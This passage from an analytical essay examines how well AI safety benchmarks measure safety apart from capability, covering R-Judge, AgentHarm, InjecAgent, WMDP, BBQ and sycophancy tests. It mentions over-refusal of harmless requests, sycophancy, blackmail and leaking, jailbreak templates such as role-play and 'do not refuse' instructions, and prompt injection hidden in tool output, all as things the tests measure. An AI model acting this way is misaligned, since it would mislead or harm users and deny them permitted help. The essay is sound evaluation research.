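Their results for balanced accuracy on R-Judge show how the method works on a score that does track capability, since its correlation with MMLU was 0.71. After the adjustment, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.19 with success on customer-service tasks, 0.04 with avoiding blackmail or leaks, and −0.20 with jailbreak safety. We would expect these results if balanced accuracy mostly reflected capability, but 19 or 20 models are too few to be sure. The approximate interval for the 0.04 correlation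 runs from −0.42 to 0.49. Recognising unsafe records is also a different skill from behaving safely, so a test could measure recognition well without predicting any of the three outcomes.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggests a similar adjustment for future work, which is to remove from each benchmark's scores what the first principal component of all the benchmarks predicts, then compare what remains. Most of the paper's benchmarks test safety, so the component could also include a safety property that many of them share, and removing it would hide the agreement between those benchmarks. A component built only from the capability benchmarks would avoid this problem.

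### Correlation and slope

Because a rank correlation doesn't show how much the scores differ, Ren and colleagues consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a steep slope (the average change in safety score per unit of capability). For a straight line fitted in the usual way,

slope = r × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capabilities scores)

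where r is the Pearson correlation. The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, using the chat models' standard deviation of 2.97 for capability. The last column shows the average gain from the capability of Llama-2 7B Chat (−1.86) to that of Llama-2 70B Chat (1.21).

| Benchmark | r | Standard deviation of safety scores | Slope | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 15 points | 4.5 | 14.0 points |
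| Second | 0.9 | 1 point | 0.3 | 0.9 points |
| Third | 0.3 | 20 points | 2.0 | 6.2 points |

On the first benchmark, a developer could announce a 14-point safety gain just by releasing the larger model. A new safety technique worth 5 points would be hard to notice next to that gain. On the second benchmark, the same technique would stand out, even though the correlation is equally high. The third benchmark has a low correlation but a larger average gain than the second, so a developer could still benefit from scale there, though less predictably for any one model.

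In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, nostalgebraist pointed out that once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how much the two sets of scores vary. Nostalgebraist suggested reporting either the correlation with the variance of the safety scores, or the slope alone, since the worry is about scores that rise a lot with capability. Co-author adamk agreed that variance was the more natural description. He said the team had focused on correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks, and had not thought closely about which measure was better for detecting safetywashing. He added that scores can vary little for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

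Reporting only the slope wouldn't be enough, because a slope in percentage points can't be compared with one in Chatbot Arena rating points. The published slopes for TruthfulQA, 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models, are also hard to interpret. They can't be percentage points per unit of the published capabilities scores, because those scores span more than 12 units and accuracy would have to rise by more than 100 points. The capabilities axis was probably on a different scale. A plot of both scores for every model, with labelled axes, would show both the correlation and the size of the effect.

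### Should safety researchers work on correlated problems?

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that scale doesn't solve, drawing on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". Sutton argues that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually overtake those tuned to a fixed amount. In their forum post, Ren and colleagues add that safety researchers may have little computing power available if AI systems start to automate AI research, and shouldn't use it on goals that amount to raising intelligence.

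A research community could agree to use the Brier score only for comparing methods on one model, but Ren and colleagues expect such agreements to erode. Once a correlated metric becomes popular, developers face strong pressure to improve their scores by making their models more capable. Warnings from benchmark designers don't seem to prevent misuse, as Google DeepMind's use of BBQ showed. Ren and colleagues would rather use metrics that already control for capability, such as RMS calibration error.

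This is a good reason not to use the Brier score to rank models by safety, but researchers can still use it for experiments on one model. Journals and reviewers can check whether an experiment used the same model throughout, which is harder for the public to do with a product announcement.

The comments on the post are more about how to measure and interpret correlations than about which problems deserve effort. Some objections about priorities come from elsewhere, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge several of them. They quote Nate Soares, who argued in 2022 that a model's capabilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. A model might then behave well on every ordinary test, improve with scale, and still pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. Ren and colleagues list this among the "dubious" arguments for alignment research and reply that if such failures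 persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but the underlying problem may still deserve more work.

A correlated property can also matter because it improves too slowly. Suppose a new model makes half as many dangerous errors per conversation as the last one, but people use it ten times as often. There would be five times as many dangerous errors in total, even if the benchmark had a correlation of +1. A correlation shows the direction of improvement but not whether the final level is acceptable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues more broadly that AI safety will not be solved on its own, though it deliberately states its points without caveats.

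The improvement isn't guaranteed to continue, either. In a footnote to their post, adamk and colleagues say that correlations may change as models become more capable, as happened with TruthfulQA, and that a highly correlated benchmark may miss ways a safety property could diverge from capability. They still consider the correlation the best starting point for deciding which problems will persist. It is useful for that, but anyone deciding to stop working on a problem also needs a reason to expect the trend to continue.

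Another objection is that a dataset can be useful for safety research even if nobody treats its raw score as a safety result. GPQA, for example, was designed for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise more capable systems. In one possible experiment, non-experts answer the questions alone, then with advice from a model that may be wrong, and then after two models have debated the answer. If they get 40%, 45% and 65% right (invented figures), the relevant result is the 20-point gain from debate over ordinary advice. GPQA's capabilities correlation of 0.777 is based on how many questions the models themselves answer correctly, so it doesn't show whether debate helps people supervise them.

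Ren and colleagues accept that some people defend scalable oversight in this way, but they object that current evaluations don't separate oversight from capability. They say that many of the methods are now used to get better answers to mathematics and other questions, and that researchers increasingly call such work "scalable oversight". This objection applies to a paper that reports only a model's higher GPQA score, but it is much weaker against an experiment that measures how well people can judge the model's answers. They also say in their forum post that their analysis covers benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores, not "diagnostic" ones that check whether a model has reached some level of capability.

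*The Sweet Lesson* instead concludes from Sutton's argument that safety methods should themselves improve with more computing power. One of its examples is debate, where a longer and deeper exchange between AI assistants should give people more confidence in the result. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' position, because researchers can choose a problem that scale alone won't solve and still use a method that benefits from scale.

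Ren and colleagues hope for training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. Suppose a new form of refusal training worked better on larger models, and every developer adopted it. Jailbreak resistance would then start to rise with capability, which would raise the jailbreak benchmark's capabilities correlation. Developers could no longer cite a higher score as evidence of extra safety work, but the correlation would have risen because a safety technique worked, and researchers could turn to other problems.

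## What does a low or negative correlation show?

A capabilities correlation near zero doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety. Ren and colleagues warn in their introduction that a low correlation doesn't necessarily reflect a benchmark's quality, and they repeat the warning for three bias benchmarks with low values. But they overstate what a low correlation shows in their methods section, where they write that it indicates attributes distinct from general capability.

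A benchmark that gave each model a random score would measure nothing, and its correlation with capability would be near zero on a large panel. Anything that randomly reorders the models also pushes the correlation toward zero. A strongly negative correlation, by contrast, means that scores closely track capability but fall as it rises.

### Noise

An earlier formula described how noise in the capabilities score weakens a correlation. When the safety score is noisy too, the formula becomes

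observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of capabilities score × reliability of safety score)

where reliability is the share of a score's variation across models that isn't noise. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.80, the capabilities score has a reliability of 0.95 and the safety score has one of 0.25. Then

0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.25) = 0.39

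The benchmark's correlation with capability would fall just below the 0.40 threshold and count as low. Without the noise, the benchmark would correlate with capability almost as strongly as the SAT and ACT mathematics sections correlate with each other.

A short test can easily be this unreliable. Suppose models pass about half of the questions, and their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across the panel. With 33 questions, each score has a standard error of about 8.7 points, so reliability is 0.25. With 300 questions, reliability would be 0.75 and the observed correlation 0.68. Adding questions or repeating runs reduces this attenuation, whereas testing more models reduces only sampling error.

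A designer can estimate reliability by splitting the questions into two random halves, scoring every model on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so the designer then uses the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the reliability of the full test from the correlation r between the halves.

Wang and colleagues estimated the reliability of most of the tests in their study of agent-safety benchmarks. It was at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, the jailbreak test, MMLU and GPQA. Noise from the choice of questions therefore can't explain why AgentHarm's correlation with GPQA is only 0.12.

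Their test of blackmail and leaking was less consistent. Scores on its two halves, one for each behaviour, had a correlation of 0.54, which gives the full test a reliability of 0.70. If the capability score has a reliability of about 0.97, correcting for attenuation would move the correlation between capability and avoiding these behaviours from −0.44 to about −0.53. But blackmail and leaking are different behaviours, so some of the disagreement between the halves may be real rather than measurement error. None of these reliabilities include variation between runs, because the team ran each model only once per benchmark.

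### Ceilings and scoring faults

A saturated safety benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability. Wang and colleagues found that every model refused between 83% and 100% of the openly harmful prompts in XSTest. The correlation with capability was −0.32 and not statistically significant, but the models' refusal rates differed so little that this is poor evidence for or against a link between refusal and capability.

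*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* describes a check for such ceilings. The researchers took the gap between the best model and the median model, divided it by the range of possible scores, and dropped any benchmark where the result was below 0.05. Four of their 56 benchmarks failed. They had already stopped collecting data for several others, including RealToxicityPrompts and SALAD-Bench, because models' scores were too close together.

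The race and gender sections of BBQ's disambiguated questions failed the same check because their scores tracked capability closely across the chat models of 2024. A designer who tested only strong recent models might find a low correlation, even though the questions still mainly test reading.

Faulty scoring can also disrupt a ranking. In the same study, the prompt for bAbI, a reasoning test, asked for one-word answers. But 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52. On another test, Dyck, the scoring program could not read any of Llama-2 70B's answers. The researchers excluded both tests because the scores partly reflected how models formatted their answers. The same fault could by itself give a safety benchmark a low capabilities correlation. Checking the benchmark's reliability might not reveal the problem, because a model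 that formats its answers badly will do so in both halves of the test.

### Curves and opposite trends

A rank correlation works well when safety always rises or always falls with capability, but it can miss a relationship that changes direction. Suppose seven models, ordered from least to most capable, have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Their ρ is 0, although capability predicts safety closely at both ends. Among the four most capable models, ρ is +1. Scores like these could occur if the weakest models were too incompetent to cause harm and the strongest had thorough safety training.

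The AgentHarm scores that Wang and colleagues list for 18 models may show a similar pattern. Safety on AgentHarm has a correlation of 0.72 with GPQA among the nine models with the highest published GPQA results, and −0.07 among the other nine. The evidence is weak, because the approximate interval for the 0.72 runs from 0.01 to 0.95, and dividing a small panel after seeing the results makes patterns easy to find. Still, a scatter plot would hint that the relationship might differ among stronger models, which the overall correlation of 0.12 does not show.

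Opposite trends can also cancel out when a designer combines two measures. BBQ's ambiguous questions had a capabilities correlation of −0.373 in 2024, compared with 0.768 for the disambiguated ones. If the two parts were related only through capability, the average of their standardised scores would have a correlation of about 0.33 with capability. That would count as low, even though half of the average came from a test that tracks capability closely. Reporting each part separately avoids this.

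### How the scoring rule changes R-Judge

R-Judge's correlation with MMLU ranged from 0.16 for specificity to 0.76 for F1, although both scores come from the same answers to the same records. R-Judge could therefore count as either tracking capability or distinct from it, depending on the metric.

F1 combines recall (the share of unsafe records caught) with precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct):

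F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 301 of the 571 records are unsafe. By this formula, its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. The five real models that Wang and colleagues found below this baseline scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

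The table compares two fixed policies with five of the models. The models' recall and F1 are approximate because they are calculated from the published specificity and balanced accuracy.

| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Always "safe" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
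| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama-3.1 8B labeled nearly every record unsafe, while o3-mini rarely mislabeled safe records but missed almost half of the unsafe ones. The two models have about the same F1 but clearly different balanced accuracy.

The table also helps explain why specificity has a low correlation with capability. Specificity counts only harmless records, so it depends heavily on how readily the model flags records as unsafe. GPT-4.1 nano correctly passes more harmless records than GPT-4.1, but mainly because it flags fewer records overall. Flagging more readily lowers specificity but raises recall, whose correlation with MMLU is also modest, at 0.40. Averaging the two cancels much of this effect, so the average better reflects how well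 the model tells harmful records from harmless ones, which does correlate with capability.

The low correlation for specificity is therefore weak evidence that R-Judge measures a distinct safety property. The correlation may largely reflect each model's general tendency to answer "safe" or "unsafe". A developer could raise specificity to 1 by making a model call every record safe, but that model would be useless as a monitor.

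The choice of metric also affected comparisons with other safety tests. After adjusting for capability, R-Judge's correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaks across 18 models was +0.41 using specificity and −0.46 using recall, though neither is statistically significant. A designer could report only the metric that supports their preferred conclusion, so R-Judge results should include both metrics.

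### When incompetence counts as safety

Many safety tests record whether harm occurred, which usually requires a model to be both willing to attempt a harmful task and able to complete it. Suppose one model attempts 90% of harmful tasks and succeeds in 20% of those attempts, while another attempts 20% and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. Both complete 18% of the tasks, so both get a safety score of 82%.

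The two models pose quite different risks. If the first model's developer improved the model's skills without changing its willingness, it could complete 81% of the tasks. The second model has much less room to get worse in this way. Across a panel of models, greater skill and better refusals could offset each other and produce a capabilities correlation near zero.

AgentHarm has this problem. It contains 44 basic harmful tasks in eight categories, and its safety score is 1 minus the average share of the grading criteria that the model meets. The scoring program also records whether the model refused, but the score doesn't use that record.

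Low capability may have helped Llama-3.1 8B get the top safety score of 0.89, but weak models didn't always score high. Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA result of the 18 models and a safety score of only 0.35.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that refusals matter too. They had a Gemini model judge how often each model refused the AgentHarm tasks, and the refusal rate correlated at 0.69 with the official safety score across 19 models. The two measures overlap considerably but aren't interchangeable.

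InjecAgent shows more directly how much the treatment of failures can matter. It tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool. Some models often gave responses that the scoring program couldn't use. The share of usable responses ranged from 38.7% for Llama-3.1 8B to 100% for o3-mini, and correlated with capability at 0.55. The team left unusable responses out of its main scores, but also published results that count them all as safe or all as successful attacks.

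| Treatment of unusable responses | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3-mini | Correlation with GPQA, 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 73.7% | 71.3% | 87.3% | 0.23 |
| Leave out | 31.9% | 71.0% | 87.3% | 0.30 |
| Count as successful attacks | 12.3% | 70.3% | 87.3% | 0.56 |

The correlations in the last column are calculated from the published scores. Counting unusable responses as safe puts Llama-3.1 8B ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Llama resisted fewer than a third of the attacks when it gave a usable response. Counting them as successful attacks moves the correlation from below the 0.40 threshold to well above it. Neither assumption is realistic, because a garbled response is rarely a refusal or a completed attack.

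The best remedy is to report refusals, failed attempts and completed harm separately. A designer can also give each model harmless tasks that need the same tools and a similar number of steps. If a model can't complete those, its failure to complete the harmful tasks is weak evidence that it is unwilling to do harm.

### WMDP and hazardous knowledge

WMDP's correlations are strongly negative only because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores. Without the reversal, the overall correlation would be 0.886, which is higher than MMLU's 0.832, even though MMLU is one of the twelve benchmarks that make up the capabilities score.

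WMDP scores are therefore strongly related to capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports supporting evidence from individual answers to the benchmarks it labels "unsafe behaviour", a group that includes WMDP and a sycophancy test. After the researchers reversed these scores again, a single ability level predicted answers to these benchmarks and to capability tests almost as well as separate levels did. Using separate levels raised the AUC by only 0.016 on average, compared with 0.012 for pairs of capability tests. For the same reason, the researchers ignored the sign of a correlation when they checked whether a benchmark had the right label.

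A more capable model will usually get a worse safety score on WMDP, so a developer can't use the benchmark to present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. This is why Ren and colleagues say it isn't prone to safetywashing. But WMDP can still make a weak model look safe. Its questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would be wrong 75% of the time and would look safer than almost any competent model.

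WMDP is more useful for comparing versions of one model before and after an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Suppose a technique lowers accuracy on WMDP from 65% to 30%, close to guessing, while accuracy on MMLU only drops from 70% to 69%. The model has lost most of the hazardous knowledge that the test covers and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. That is differential progress, and WMDP's correlation across other models doesn't count against it. If accuracy on MMLU had dropped to 35%, the technique would have damaged the model in general.

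Refusals make a low correlation harder to interpret, because they can lower a model's score on questions it could have answered. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* counts a refusal as a wrong answer on tests with objectively correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 33.4%. A low score of this kind means that an ordinary user gets little help, which is valuable, but someone who got around the refusals might still get the knowledge. Designers should report the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions the model answered.

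### Sycophancy and other negative correlations

The sycophancy test, unlike WMDP, measures how models behave. Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested in 2024, the more capable ones were generally more sycophantic. The correlation was almost the same in base and chat models, so chat training is unlikely to be its main cause.

Skill may still affect sycophancy scores, because a model has to detect which answer a user prefers in order to repeat it. A weak model may miss the hints, give an independent answer by accident, and so get a good score. One way to check is to ask each model directly which answer the user seems to want, then compare sycophancy only on questions where the model identifies that answer correctly.

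Even if some of the correlation reflects skill, a user of the stronger model would still hear their own opinion repeated more often. Sycophancy meets Ren and colleagues' criterion for a good safety research problem, since scaling up those models didn't solve it. But the correlation can't show whether developers have since reversed the trend.

A negative correlation can also come from how researchers choose the models in a panel. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.418 between image classifiers' ordinary accuracy and their resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that makes small, carefully chosen changes to a picture. Of the 64 classifiers they list for this test, 52 are versions of four networks, and nearly all of those versions were trained against attacks of different strengths.

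Training against stronger attacks usually makes a classifier more resistant but somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. A panel that varies mainly in the strength of this training will therefore tend to show a negative correlation. This correlation reflects the accuracy lost to the defence. To find out whether a larger or better network with the same defence would be more or less resistant, researchers would instead have to vary the network and keep the training fixed.

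### What positive evidence looks like

To show that a benchmark measures a safety property, a designer needs evidence that its scores agree with something relevant to that property. Campbell and Fiske's 1959 framework requires two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same property agree, ideally even when they use different methods. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less with tests of other properties. Because random scores would also have a low capabilities correlation, a low correlation supports only discriminant validity.

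Psychologists often compare a new test with one that has already been validated. AI researchers can rarely do that, because few benchmarks have been validated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* therefore compares each benchmark with a group of benchmarks that share its label. Across 53 models, the average correlation was 0.29 higher within capability labels than within safety labels. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models aren't responsible for it.

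The researchers found the same pattern in answers to individual questions. Giving each model a separate ability level for each test raised the AUC by an average of 0.032 for pairs of tests with the same safety label and 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label. Knowing how a model did on one safety test was therefore less useful for predicting its answers on another with the same label than it was for capability tests.

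Weak agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is bad. The study gives the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing, which need not correlate with each other. Someone could similarly define "bias" or "safety" as a collection of separate problems. But they would then need to justify each part on its own, and a good result on one part wouldn't imply good results on the rest.

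To test whether a benchmark is labelled correctly, the study ignores the signs of correlations and subtracts the benchmark's average correlation with its supposed group from its average correlation with another group. By this measure, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with bias tests, by 0.15. The gap was 0.12 among the older models and 0.18 among the newer ones. DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks models to predict people's incomes, correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with bias tests, by 0.14.

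The same method can also support a benchmark's label. OR-Bench tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Its correlations with other over-refusal tests were 0.52 to 0.62 stronger than its correlations with tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension. However, a language model grades all the over-refusal tests and none of those capability tests. Similarly, BBQ uses multiple-choice questions, as do several of the reasoning tests. Some of the correlation in both cases may therefore come from a shared grading method or question format.

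Overall rankings can also agree when answers to individual questions don't. CALM, a bias benchmark, had a correlation of 0.57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark in which models decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. Yet using separate ability levels for the two benchmarks raised the AUC by 0.063, about as much as for the average pair of refusal and over-refusal tests. The correlation alone doesn't justify relabeling CALM as a reasoning test. The AUC increase isn't conclusive either, because the statistical model assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability.

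### The case for AgentHarm

The best example of convergent evidence in the study by Wang and colleagues is the agreement between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Its prompts come from StrongREJECT, a collection designed to measure how much useful help a jailbroken model gives. The table shows partial correlations between three of the safety benchmarks and the study's outside measures, controlling for MMLU and GPQA scores.

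| Benchmark | Success on customer-service tasks | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |

AgentHarm correlates most strongly with the one outcome that measures compliance with harmful requests, as we would expect if AgentHarm measures that too. The interval around the correlation of 0.72 is wide, so the true correlation could be modest or very strong.

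The agreement persisted in several checks. Used separately, the three jailbreak templates gave partial correlations of 0.44 (a role-play), 0.70 (an instruction not to refuse) and 0.62 (an instruction to begin the answer in a compliant way), so no single template accounts for the result. Replacing AgentHarm's official score with the refusal rate judged by Gemini gave 0.67, which makes it less likely that the agreement comes mainly from weak models failing at harmful tasks.

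Some models might also do well on both tests by refusing almost everything. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm scores with refusals of harmless XSTest prompts and found a partial correlation of −0.01 across 17 models. This is evidence against blanket refusal as an explanation, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

Some agreement was likely because the two tests overlap in what they measure and both use OpenAI models as graders. The result supports AgentHarm as a measure of harmful compliance, but not of safety in general. AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaks was only 0.13. R-Judge specificity has a similarly low correlation with capability, but it lacks comparable support. Its strongest relationship, with avoiding blackmail or leaks, weakened on a larger panel.
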